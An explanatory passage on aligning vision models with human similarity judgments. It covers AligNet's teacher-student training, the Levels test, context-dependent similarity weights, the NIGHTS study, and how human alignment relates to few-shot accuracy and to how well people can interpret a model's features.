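A more thorough approach is to retrain all of a network's parameters. This is difficult because the millions of THINGS questions that people have answered cover relatively few images. Lampinen and Greff explain that large models trained directly on these answers soon fit them too closely and lose much of what they had learned. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by using the human answers to generate many more.

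The first step is to make a teacher. The researchers took SigLIP-SO400M, a large model trained on captioned images, and left its parameters unchanged. They trained only a linear transformation of its output,

x′ = Wx + b

with a penalty that kept W close to a plain rescaling of the whole space. They also trained the teacher to match the estimated probability of each human answer, so that it would be unsure where people disagree. It predicted 61.7% of the THINGS choices, against a human agreement ceiling of about 67%.

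In the second step, the teacher labels new images. The researchers ran the ImageNet photographs through it and used a clustering program to sort the results into broad groups. They then repeatedly drew two images from one group and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave each of the three pairs of being the most similar. This produced millions of artificial odd-one-out judgments about a million images.

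Finally, they trained other models, the students, on these judgments. If the teacher gives the three pairs the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the student gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃, training reduces

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/q₃)

This penalty is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it is about 0.34. A second penalty discourages large changes to the student's original parameters, to preserve the fine distinctions it has already learned.

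After this training, ViT-B represented lizards as closer to other animals and further from plants and fruit. More generally, images from the same basic category moved closer together, and images from different broad categories moved apart. The student models also became much more similar to one another. This is expected because they share a teacher, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

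### The Levels test

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people to see which distinctions had improved. Their test, called Levels, has three kinds of question. Coarse questions compare very different categories, fine-grained questions compare things within one category, and class-boundary questions test whether a model can tell which image belongs to a different class.

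| Kind of question | Original models | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine-grained | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% for a captioning model, up to 93.7% for a classifier | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The weakest original model was barely better than guessing on the coarse questions. After training, even the weakest student scored above the level of agreement among people. This is possible because the test scores models against the most common answer, while the human figure measures how often one person gives the answer that most of the others gave. Individuals sometimes disagree with the majority, so a model that learns the typical answers can score higher than they do.

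Most models improved on fine-grained questions, but none reached the level of human agreement. The best original model, an early version of DINO, scored 62.9%, and no student did better. Classifiers were good at class boundaries from the start because they are trained to separate classes.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 for the original models to about 0.5 for the students.

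The researchers also tested two models that process both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models, but did clearly worse than the students. Google has since released newer Gemini models, so these results may not hold for current ones.

Training on human-like judgments also helped with ordinary tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well models classified new images when given one labelled example of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Changes such as moving the representations of lizards away from those of plants and fruit should help a model learn from one example.

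### Why ordinary training leaves broad relations loose

Standard training hardly rewards these broad relations. Ordinary labels count every wrong answer as equally wrong, so a classifier gains nothing directly from placing tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Similarly, models that match images with captions are trained to keep each image close to its own caption and away from other captions, but once a group of images is far enough from the rest, its exact position makes little difference to the training score.

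The 2023 study left open whether captions lack the necessary information or training fails to use it. The success of a small transformation favours the second explanation, at least for the relations it recovered. The AligNet researchers did not test language models, but they expect similar gaps there because these models learn mainly to choose between likely next words and so get little training in relating a word to unlikely ones.

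### Weights that depend on context

AligNet still gives each image a fixed position, whereas people's weights change with what else they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* adds a context image c, from which a small network computes a table A_c. The similarity of images i and j in that context is then

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀA_cxⱼ

so a picture of a deer can increase the weight of being an animal, and a picture of a truck the weight of being a vehicle. The researchers trained this network on about a million questions and compared it with a transformation that ignores the context:

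| Model | No adjustment | Fixed transformation | Weights that depend on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT classifier after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Including context raised every model's score by about 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation. With context included, AligNet barely changed SigLIP's score but raised the classifier's by more than 13 points. The classifier seems to have needed a deeper change than any reweighting of its final representation.

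The way the researchers built the questions probably exaggerates the benefit of context. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers then grouped those two with an image the person had not picked, and counted the unpicked image as the odd one out. But people had judged only how similar each image was to the central one, so a model that ignored the central image lacked the main basis for their choice.

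### When human judgments help, and when they do harm

The effect of alignment depends on which human judgments a model learns from. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 groups of three generated images. The images in a group show roughly the same things but differ in layout, pose, colour or number of objects. People chose which of two images was more like the third, and the set includes only groups on which they all agreed.

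Training on these choices improved object counting in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also helped in 27 of 36 comparisons on estimating distances in a scene, and in 16 of 20 on dividing a picture into its objects. Counting may have improved because many of the NIGHTS images differ in how many objects they show.

But the same training often made models worse at classifying natural photographs, including flowers and breeds of pet. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that it weakened distinctions between categories that look alike. In AligNet's tests, however, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pets when given one example of each breed. One difference between the methods, besides their human data, is that AligNet was designed to preserve fine distinctions. For the tasks Sundaram and colleagues tested, NIGHTS was much more useful than THINGS.

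More capable models do not always start out more human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger models, longer training and stronger alterations of the training images reduced agreement with people, although these changes usually improve classification. The test used TID2013, a collection of distorted pictures, so the finding concerns how people perceive distortions rather than how they group animals or tools.

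*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) likewise notes evidence that some models with low agreement scores do better at classification, so a departure from human judgment is not always a defect. The relation between agreement and performance can even be U-shaped. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models with very high or very low agreement needed much less data to learn new tasks than those in between.

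### Should models match people?

Human-like categories are useful partly because they help people predict what a model will do and check why it did it. If a model groups lizards with other animals, someone who has seen it handle a snake correctly has some basis for guessing how it will handle a lizard. Guessing is harder if the model groups lizards with ferns.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understand the features of six vision transformers. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active areas marked, and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, an ordinary classifier scored 86, while four newer models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People understood features better in models that agreed more with human judgments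 about broad categories (a correlation of 0.84). Agreement on fine distinctions and accuracy at labelling photographs had no clear relation to how well people understood the features.

With only six models, that correlation is uncertain, and it doesn't show that alignment causes the difference. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* tests this more directly by comparing DINOv2 with a version trained on human similarity judgments. People understood the aligned version's features significantly better. Those features were also more confined to one part of the picture and visually less rich, so they may be clearer partly because they contain less detail.

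People's confidence in their descriptions of a model's features is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict where those features will be active. Colin and colleagues studied six models, and people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but scored lowest when predicting where those features would be active.

The opposing argument is that features people can't readily understand may be accurate and useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that such "superhuman" features may partly explain the success of newer models. Ilyas and colleagues found faint patterns that are reliable clues in ordinary photographs even though nobody can see them. Removing such features could make a model easier to check but less accurate. A system that looks for signs of disease, for example, might need to use differences that people overlook.

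It is also unclear which human judgments a model should match. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments vary between individuals and cultures and contain errors and contradictions, and they conclude that "perfect alignment to human performance may not always be desirable". Even one person's answers depend on the task, as in Goodman's example of the pilot and the bystander at the airport.

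Part of this dispute disappears if a system can use more than one measure of similarity. A linear transformation leaves the original representation available, so the same network could make decisions using its own distances and explain them using human-like ones. But the explanations would then not describe how the decisions were made, so checking them would serve no purpose. If people need to verify how a model reached its answer, the human-like categories have to affect the answer itself, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat.
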